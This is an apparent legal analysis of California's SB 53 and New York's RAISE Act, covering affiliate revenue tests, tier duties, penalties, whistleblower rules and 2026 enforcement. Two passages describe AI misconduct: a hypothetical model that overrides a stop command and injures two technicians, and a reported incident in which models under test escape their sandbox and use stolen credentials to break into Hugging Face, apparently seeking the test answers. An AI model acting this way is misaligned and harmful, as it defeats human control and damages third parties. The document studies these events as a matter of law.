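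Under Rule 405, control depends on the facts of each case. Securities Law Blog's *Who Is An Affiliate And Why Does It Matter* (2023) quotes SEC staff guidance that being an officer, a director or a 10% shareholder is only one fact to consider. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclaimer of control* allows a company registering securities to deny that control exists where there is reasonable doubt, if it also discloses the relevant facts. Neither state law has a similar procedure. A lab that is unsure whether an investor controls it has to decide for itself and risk a lawsuit if the Attorney General disagrees.

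### A wholly owned lab

Corrow Group runs hotels and has $8 billion in revenue. It owns all of a holding company, which owns all of Corrow AI, a lab with no sales. Corrow AI becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. Corrow Group's revenue counts despite the holding company between them, because control can pass through intermediaries. The revenue of Corrow Group's other subsidiaries also counts, because they share a parent with the lab. The result is the same under every definition in the table.

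A lab's subsidiaries also count. If a lab with $300 million in revenue controls a software company with $250 million in sales to outside customers, their combined revenue is $550 million and the lab is a large frontier developer.

### A minority investor

Pellmore, a cloud company with $40 billion in revenue, owns 30% of Linmoor, a lab that has trained a frontier model and has $120 million in revenue. Linmoor's own revenue is far below the $500 million threshold, but if Pellmore controls Linmoor, their revenues are counted together and total $40.12 billion.

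Suppose first that Pellmore appoints one of Linmoor's seven directors and can veto a sale of the company. This probably isn't control under Rule 405, since Pellmore can block one decision but can't direct how Linmoor is run. The federal foreign-investment rules similarly list some minority-shareholder protections that don't confer control by themselves, and a committee judges others case by case, according to a related definition in the Code of Federal Regulations. The arms-export rule would presume that Pellmore has control if no other shareholder has as many votes, but Pellmore could rebut this.

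If Pellmore can appoint four of the seven directors, it almost certainly has control despite owning only 30%, because it can decide who runs the company. That would be true even if Pellmore left the directors alone, since Rule 405 requires only that it possess the power, not that it use it.

The hardest cases involve contracts. An agreement might require Pellmore's approval for Linmoor's annual budget, its choice of chief executive and the release of each model. Each approval right is formally a veto, but together they could let Pellmore shape most of what Linmoor does, and Rule 405 expressly includes control by contract. A court could decide either way, although finding control seems the better answer if Linmoor can't operate without Pellmore's consent.

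An exclusive computing contract is weaker evidence of control. A supplier that can switch off a lab's computers has a lot of influence over it, but suppliers don't ordinarily direct their customers' management.

Several investors can also jointly control a lab. Suppose three companies each own 20% of a lab and agree to vote as a bloc. According to Securities Law Blog, courts and the SEC treat each member of a group with collective power over a company as a control person. Under that approach, the lab would add the revenue of all three companies to its own. If they vote independently, it would probably add none of their revenue.

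New York will require a privately held large frontier developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. But only companies in the upper tier file these statements. If Linmoor concludes that Pellmore doesn't control it, Linmoor files nothing, and the state doesn't see the ownership information it would need to check that conclusion.

### Two companies with the same founder

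A founder holds 80% of the votes in an AI lab with $90 million in revenue and 60% of the votes in a freight company with $700 million. Neither company owns shares in the other, but they are affiliates because the founder controls both. Their combined revenue of $790 million makes the lab a large frontier developer. The freight company has no duties because it has not trained a frontier model.

This assumes that an individual can be the common controller. New York's definition of "person" expressly includes individuals. SB 53 does not define the word, but it uses "natural person" when it requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, which suggests that "person" alone covers both people and companies.

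The answer is less certain if the founder is the freight company's chief executive and holds 35% of its votes, with the rest spread among thousands of small shareholders. In practice the founder may win every vote. That could count as control under Rule 405 and the foreign-investment rule, but not under a simple majority test.

The same principle applies to investment funds. If a fund controls both a lab and a supermarket chain with $2 billion in revenue, the lab is in the upper tier. A fund that owns 10% of each company, with no special rights, probably controls neither.

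### An acquisition in the middle of a year

Sedgeway, a start-up with a frontier model, had $40 million in revenue in 2026. On 1 July 2027 it becomes a wholly owned subsidiary of Orrin, which had $12 billion in revenue in 2026. Sedgeway is in the lower tier until the purchase, and it is clearly in the upper tier from 1 January 2028 if Orrin's revenue stays near that level. The text is unclear about which tier Sedgeway is in from July through December 2027.

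One could add up last year's revenue for Sedgeway and its current affiliates. Orrin becomes an affiliate on 1 July 2027, so the total is $12.04 billion and Sedgeway changes tier on the day of the purchase. One could also count a company's revenue only if it was an affiliate when it earned the money. The definition uses the past tense, "together with its affiliates collectively had", and Sedgeway and Orrin had no connection in 2026. Under this reading, Sedgeway would stay in the lower tier until the new year.

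Counting current affiliates seems the better reading. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the upper tier as the "better-resourced" developers, and Sedgeway has Orrin's resources from the day of the purchase. But under this reading a company can change tier mid-year with no grace period, so a cautious buyer would have a framework ready before completing the purchase.

The choice also affects when a lab leaves the upper tier. If Orrin sells Sedgeway to its employees on 1 October 2028, Sedgeway returns to the lower tier that day if current affiliates count, but stays in the upper tier until at least the end of 2028 if affiliates are counted as they were in 2027. Counting current affiliates therefore moves companies both into and out of the upper tier sooner, and a large company could use this to move a lab to the lower tier by selling it shortly before a risky release.

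Orrin might instead buy Sedgeway's models and hire its staff without buying the company. Then there is no affiliate to count. Orrin itself hasn't trained a frontier model, so on a literal reading it isn't a frontier developer until it starts training one. Rule 405 defines a "predecessor" for cases where one business takes over most of another's assets. Neither state's definitions include an equivalent, although New York requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes.

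## What each tier must do, and who can be fined

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer is also a frontier developer, so it must meet the duties of both tiers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets different deadlines, fees and penalties.

| SB 53 | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model | Seven basic items | The same items, plus four summaries about catastrophic risk |
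| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Same |
| Materially false or misleading statements | Banned if about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also banned if about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Publish it, follow it, review it every year, and publish material changes within 30 days |
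| Catastrophic risk from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The California Legislature chose seven items for the report:

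- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

All seven items could fit on one page, and none of them concerns the model's dangers. If a lower-tier lab's own tests showed that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the lab could leave that result out of the report, as long as it said nothing misleading about the risk.

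Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Selling access and publishing the weights both count. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it or help develop it doesn't count, and neither does using it in-house. A lower-tier lab could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research for years without publishing anything about it.

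The act doesn't define "substantially modified". An upper-tier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A lower-tier developer can decide case by case and doesn't have to disclose its reasons.

The upper tier's report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, how involved outside evaluators were, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Companies in either tier may put the required information in a model card or system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

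A developer can redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The power to redact matters mostly to the upper tier, because the seven basic items contain little that a company would want to hide.

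### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. It is unclear whether this warning replaces the 15-day report. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that it does. But the police need the warning to respond, and the Office of Emergency Services needs the report to track incidents across the industry, so a careful company would do both.

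Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. All incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information for the Governor and the Legislature. If there are only one or two incident reports in a year, the office may struggle to say much about them without identifying the company.

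### Statements about risk

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the act requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

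A lower-tier developer can comply most simply by saying nothing about catastrophic risk, since its transparency report doesn't have to mention the subject. If it voluntarily publishes its risk assessments, it takes on a legal risk that competitors avoid by staying silent. An upper-tier developer must address the subject, because it has to publish both a framework and summaries of its assessments.

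### The frontier AI framework

An upper-tier company's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
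5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

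The act requires the company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standards. A company could probably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it uses outside evaluators for only some of its models.

The company must comply with its own framework. If it promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, it violates SB 53 if it skips the test. A more cautious company that makes detailed promises therefore has more ways to break the law than one that makes vague ones.

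A company can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act doesn't settle whether a change can take effect before the company publishes it. Suppose a company drops a promise of outside testing on 1 June, releases an untested model on 5 June, and publishes the new framework on 28 June. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to follow the version on its website until it replaced it. The company could answer that the 30-day period only makes sense if a change can take effect before publication.

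Upper-tier companies, but not lower-tier ones, must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. They are confidential, and they give the state some information about models that the public has never seen.

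### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer in either tier may not prevent a covered employee from disclosing a danger or a violation, or retaliate against one who does. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

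The protection applies when the employee goes to federal authorities or the Attorney General, or raises the matter inside the company with a superior or with a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or fix it. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports.

Most of a lab's staff probably aren't covered employees under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Employees who aren't covered can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report violations of the law.

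The general law may not protect an employee who warns about a project that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer who maintains a lab's training software isn't a covered employee. If she tells the Attorney General that the lab concealed a critical safety incident, the general law protects her, because the lab had a duty to report it. But she may have no protection if she warns that the lab's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, since SB 53 doesn't prohibit training such a model. A colleague on the risk team could give the same warning and be protected.

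Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can display a notice at the workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice once a year and have them acknowledge it.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists the anonymous channel among the duties of frontier developers generally, but SB 53 requires it only of large ones.

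An employee can sue a developer in either tier for violating these rules. According to Latham & Watkins, the court can award damages, an injunction and legal costs. If she was dismissed, for example, the employee has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

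### The penalty applies only to the upper tier

Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code contains SB 53's civil penalty. It applies to "a large frontier developer" that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires, or produces one that doesn't comply;
- makes a banned false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
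- fails to comply with its own framework.

The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

A lower-tier lab also has to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no penalty under the act for breaking any of these rules. Some law firms' summaries miss this. Latham & Watkins describes the $1 million penalty as applying to a frontier developer's violations, and Steptoe doesn't mention the developer's size when describing it. ZwillGen correctly limits the penalty to large frontier developers.

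A court would probably treat the omission as deliberate, because elsewhere in the act the Legislature switched carefully between "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", sometimes in neighbouring sentences. Courts are also reluctant to impose a penalty on someone whom the text doesn't mention. One could still argue that the omission was a drafting mistake, since it's odd to create a duty with no penalty for ignoring it, and the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally.

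Who can be fined is less clear when a developer changes tier. Suppose a lower-tier lab misses a December deadline for reporting an incident and enters the upper tier on 1 January. The lab would argue that no penalty applied to it when it broke the rule. The Attorney General could reply that the lab is now a large frontier developer and still hasn't filed the report.

The act also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company operates for 60 days without a required framework, a court might count one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $60 million. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that puts a company in the upper tier.

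### Other legal routes

A lower-tier lab could still be sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), even though SB 53 sets no penalty for lower-tier labs. The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices by businesses of any size. California courts generally treat a practice that violates another statute as "unlawful", even if that statute doesn't allow anyone to sue over it. The Attorney General could therefore sue a lower-tier lab for failing to publish a transparency report and ask for a court order and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

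The lab would answer that the Legislature chose to spare smaller companies from penalties and that the state shouldn't use another law to undo that choice. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument. SB 53 states that its duties are cumulative with those in other laws and that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law. And although it sets no penalty for a lower-tier lab that skips the report, it never permits the lab to skip it.

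The size of a UCL penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. For a lab with 4,000 customers, a missing report might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, or as one violation per customer, with a maximum of $10 million. A court order may be more useful than a penalty, because a lab that ignored the order could be held in contempt.

Private parties can also sue under the UCL, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can ask for a court order and the return of their money, but not for civil penalties. Few people could show that they lost money because a lab failed to list its model's supported languages.

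A person injured by a model may be able to sue its developer for negligence. SB 53 doesn't create this right, but it leaves existing rights in place. Latham & Watkins explains that another California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Negligence law and AB 316 apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

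Cities and counties can't fill the gap with their own fines, because SB 53 overrides any local law passed from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### An example: a release and an accident

Marrick, an invented lab, had $80 million in revenue in 2025 and has no affiliates, so it is in the lower tier throughout 2026. It finishes training a frontier model in February and lets two universities evaluate it in March. This isn't a deployment, so Marrick doesn't have to publish anything yet.

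Marrick's own tests show that the model is unusually good at planning the synthesis of toxic chemicals. When Marrick starts selling access on 4 May, its website must have the seven basic items but doesn't have to mention the test results.

Marrick also uses the model to run an automated chemistry laboratory. On 3 July the model overrides a stop command and keeps heating a reactor, which bursts and burns two technicians. Marrick first blames a faulty valve. On 6 July an engineer reads the logs and realises what the model did. Marrick had lost control of a frontier model and people were injured, so this is a critical safety incident, even though Marrick was using the model internally.

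The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Marrick knew about the injuries on 3 July but didn't learn of the loss of control until 6 July, so it probably has until 21 July to report. If the model is still running a second reactor that Marrick can't shut down, Marrick must warn an appropriate authority, such as the fire department, within 24 hours.

Suppose Marrick's chief executive doesn't report the accident and announces that the company's controls rule out any catastrophic accident, knowing this is false. Marrick has broken the reporting rule and the rule on false statements, but the penalty in SB 53 doesn't apply. Its head of safety, a covered employee, tells the Attorney General about the accident, and Marrick fires her. She can sue, and the Attorney General could bring a UCL case. Without her disclosure, the state might never have learned about the accident.

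Now suppose that Marrick's revenue in 2025 was $800 million, which puts it in the upper tier for all of 2026. It must have a published framework before any of these events. Suppose the framework sets a threshold for chemical-weapons risk and commits Marrick to adding extra filters to any model that exceeds it. When the test results exceed the threshold, Marrick must add the filters before it sells access, and it must summarise the assessment and the results in its transparency report. If Marrick has also assessed the catastrophic risk of letting the model run the laboratory, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment on its regular schedule, possibly before the accident.

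After the accident, the incident deadlines are the same as before. The biggest difference is what happens if Marrick breaks the rules.

| What Marrick does | Marrick in the lower tier | Marrick in the upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes no transparency report | No SB 53 penalty | Up to $1 million |
| Releases the model without the promised filters | No framework to break | Up to $1 million |
| Doesn't report the accident | No SB 53 penalty | Up to $1 million |
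| Makes a false statement about its controls | No SB 53 penalty | Up to $1 million |
| Dismisses its head of safety for her disclosure | She can sue | She can sue |

If Marrick were in the upper tier and a court counted each of the first four as one violation, it could owe $4 million, or 0.5% of its 2025 revenue. The employee's case would be the same whichever tier Marrick was in.

### Enforcement in 2026

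California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. The best-known disputes have involved OpenAI, which is in the upper tier.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from, for example, acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk level but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

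The accusation depended on OpenAI's own promises. A lower-tier lab could have released the same model with the same safeguards and broken no rule, because it wouldn't have needed a framework. OpenAI's reply also shows that a violation can be hard to prove when the company wrote the rule and the wording is unclear.

A more serious incident followed in July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models exploited an unknown flaw to get from their isolated environment to the internet, then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

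According to the state, OpenAI had no duty to report the hack under SB 53 because it didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

KQED also says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. This seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A stronger reason the incident might not be reportable is that deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED describes incident reporting as a duty of the largest developers, but the same rule, with the same gap, applies to both tiers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious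 incidents.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California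 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per UCL violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Having to change its practices and give up profits could therefore matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

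OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack. The court hasn't decided whether the allegations are true, but the legal theory doesn't depend on OpenAI's size, so California could bring the same two claims against a lower-tier lab whose agents attacked another company.

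Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed a private suit under the UCL against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026), which goes far beyond anything in SB 53. To win, the groups will have to show that the companies' practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and that they lost money or property because of those practices.

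## How California settled on a revenue line

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law used a threshold based on a model's training cost rather than its developer's revenue. Lawmakers added a revenue threshold to SB 53 only in July 2025, setting it at $100 million, and raised it to $500 million less than two months later.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), the developer would have estimated that cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Actual spending wouldn't have counted, so cheap electricity at a company's own data centre couldn't have brought a model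 below the threshold.

Supporters said the cost test would protect small companies. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, argued that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties. But a start-up that exceeded the cost threshold would have had the same duties as the largest company in the industry, even if it had no revenue.

A cost test also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If rental prices halved from their October 2026 level, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $192 million to $96 million, below SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The bill would then no longer have covered a model just over the compute threshold, even though the model was just as capable. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Since a model had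 to pass both tests, the agency could not have brought the cheaper models back in. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold every year with inflation.

Newsom instead objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold and added a test of company size.

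### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

The expert group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report sorted the thresholds a law could use into four kinds and took no position on any bill.

| What the threshold measures | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue or number of employees | Can shield small companies | Misses small developers of powerful models; catches big companies that are only trying out AI |
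| The cost of the model | Training compute | Established methods of measurement; known before training; data-centre operators may be able to check it | Weak guide to risk; differs by type of model; needs frequent updating as training becomes more efficient |
| The model | Score on a test of hacking ability | Measures a danger directly; outsiders may be able to repeat the test | Known only after training; little agreement on which tests to trust |
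| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Tracks how widely society depends on the model | Known only after release; developers of open models may not know who uses them |

The group added three practical considerations: how early a company can know whether it is covered, how easily it can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. A law can't sensibly regulate how a company trains a model if the company learns only after release that the law applies. And if each company decides for itself whether it is covered, many may do nothing. The group cited an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

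The group mainly advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. If they want to encourage start-ups, an exemption based on revenue or head count may be appropriate. If they want to prevent misuse, they could use the results of tests for dangerous abilities. But the group called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" for AI, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by a conventional measure such as head count. It advised against using training compute alone, and thought compute worked best as an easy first filter.

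Both sides in the debate over SB 53 could find something here to quote, and both did.

### From compute alone to $100 million

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. In April 2025, it would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By 8 July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, had added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. These duties applied to every "large developer", which the July draft defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the draft had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's bill.

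Wiener's July draft of SB 53 had no revenue test, and one of its findings gave a reason for leaving it out. The finding was that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers", those spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The draft also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, so long as the definition applied to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. The bill was therefore aimed at well-resourced companies before it had a revenue test, but the draft relied on compute to identify them.

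The revenue test appeared eight days later in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July. The staff set out amendments that Wiener had accepted, including a requirement of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. They gave two reasons for it: the California Report had warned against relying on compute alone, and a revenue test would avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups.

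Only the second reason is convincing. The experts objected to compute largely because it predicts risk poorly, and revenue predicts it no better. Revenue does help if the purpose is to spare companies with little income.

The $100 million figure came from Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July. The company suggested limiting transparency rules to the largest developers and gave examples of cut-offs it had discussed internally: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It invited start-ups to say what the figures should be. The committee used the revenue figure and left out the spending alternative without explaining why.

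The amendments also appear to have deleted the finding that compute alone identified highly resourced developers, since it is not in the enacted law. Keeping it would have been awkward, because if it was true, the new revenue test exempted only companies that could already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

This first version counted only the developer's own revenue. The September text added the revenue of its affiliates.

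### From $100 million to $500 million

On 20 August the bill still contained independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analysed the version of 17 July. By 5 September it looked quite different. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the amendments:

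- raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed the annual independent audits that would have started in 2030;
- struck the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, leaving the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature instead;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- gave frontier developers below the revenue line a shorter list of duties.

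The last change had the opposite effect of the others. In the July version, a company below the revenue line had no duties.

| Annual revenue of a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Draft of 8 July | After the July amendments | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | None | Some duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Some duties |
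| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The company with $300 million got a much lighter law in September, while the one with $50 million went from no duties to a few. (The full set of duties also shrank, so "all duties" means less in the last column than in the first.)

It is harder to establish who wanted $500 million, because the committee did not attribute the figure to anyone. Nor did it explain why $500 million was better than, say, $250 million. It listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was changed further.

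Those last three groups wrote a joint letter about the September text. In the passages the committee reprinted, they argued against having a revenue line, rather than for a higher one. They wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies can also build risky models. They quoted the California Report's warning about developer-level thresholds and gave DeepSeek as their example.

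DeepSeek is a poor example because, by the calculation given earlier, DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute threshold, so the model would have been outside SB 53 with or without a revenue test. The letter's general point, which *More on SB 53* also makes, is stronger: revenue is a weak indicator of danger. But that objection applies to any test of company size, so choosing a different measure of size wouldn't answer it.

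Anthropic supported the amended bill, although the revenue line was now five times the figure it had suggested. In its letter, it approved of exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. But the lighter tier contains only companies that have trained such a model or started to, even if small companies in general may be less likely to do so.

*More on SB 53* attributes the exemption to Wiener's coalition-building rather than to a principled view of risk. This explanation fits the committee's remark about opposition concerns, but it doesn't identify which coalition member wanted the higher threshold.

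### Does revenue find the well-resourced companies?

SB 53 doesn't define "well-resourced", but it most naturally means able to afford the upper tier's duties. If those duties cost $5 million a year, they would take 5% of a company's revenue at the old $100 million line and 1% at the new $500 million line. That is a fair argument for the higher figure, although the committee didn't make it.

A revenue test can misjudge a company's resources because revenue isn't the only source of money. Two hypothetical labs, Ostrel and Varden, have each spent $200 million training a frontier model. Ostrel has no revenue but has raised $3 billion from investors and still has most of it. Varden sells $600 million of software a year but spends $620 million. Ostrel is in the lower tier, though it could pay for the upper tier's duties with the interest on its savings. Varden is in the upper tier and may have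 to cut other spending to pay for those duties. If the upper tier is meant for well-resourced companies, Ostrel belongs there more than Varden does.

At current prices, almost any company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay for some compliance staff, which supports the deleted finding. The $5 million cost is about a fortieth of the computing cost of one training run at the threshold. A defender of the revenue test could answer that the duties recur every year and so should depend on recurring income, since investors' money runs out. This argument would be more persuasive if the cost were large compared with what frontier labs spend.

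That may not last. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $192 million run would cost $24 million after six years. Quite small companies could then afford to train what the law defines as frontier models, and the revenue test would protect the kind of start-up the committee had in mind. The case for the test therefore gets stronger the longer the compute threshold stays unchanged.

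Critics also object that the revenue test counts income unrelated to AI. But the compute test already excludes companies that are only trying out AI, and if a hospital chain does train a frontier model, its hospital income is a good sign that it can afford to comply. The objection would be stronger if revenue were meant to measure a company's importance in AI.

*More on SB 53* raises a further worry, that a fixed revenue line discourages companies from growing past it. It compares the line to France's threshold of 50 employees, where a company takes on extra legal duties. The size of this effect depends on what the duties cost. If they cost $5 million a year and a lab keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar it earns, earning $504 million instead of $500 million would bring in $2 million and cost $5 million, so the lab would do better to stop at $500 million. Once it expects to earn more than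 $510 million, it gains by growing. Only labs that would otherwise finish the year in that $10 million band have a reason to hold back, and a lab whose sales grow by half each year is unlikely to land there. A lab also has less control over its sales than a French employer with 49 staff has over whether to hire one more person.

The same essay points out that exemptions favour large buyers who contract out the regulated work to smaller companies. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could pay an independent lab $250 million to train a frontier model for it. If the lab had no other income and the bank didn't control it, the lab would be in the lower tier and the bank would probably be in neither. The fee counts as the lab's revenue, so two such contracts in a year would bring the lab to the edge of the upper tier.

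### The case for a simple test

Revenue is an appealing measure partly because companies already calculate it for tax authorities, lenders and investors, and outside accountants often check it. A company that understated its revenue to stay in the lower tier would have to keep a second set of figures or mislead its investors too. A company can also usually determine its tier before it starts a training run.

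Outsiders often can't easily check whether a developer is above the revenue line. Public companies publish their accounts, but private ones generally don't have to, and many AI labs are private. The Attorney General can demand records in an investigation, but journalists and rivals usually have to rely on leaks and announcements.

A wrong result also matters less than it would have in July 2025, because Ostrel still has the lower tier's duties. The state and the public lose Ostrel's framework and risk assessments.

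*More on SB 53* acknowledges another argument for sparing smaller companies. If compliance is expensive, applying every duty to everyone could protect established labs from competition. This argument is weak for Ostrel, which has billions of dollars, but stronger for a lab that has spent nearly everything it raised on a single training run.

### Other measures of resources

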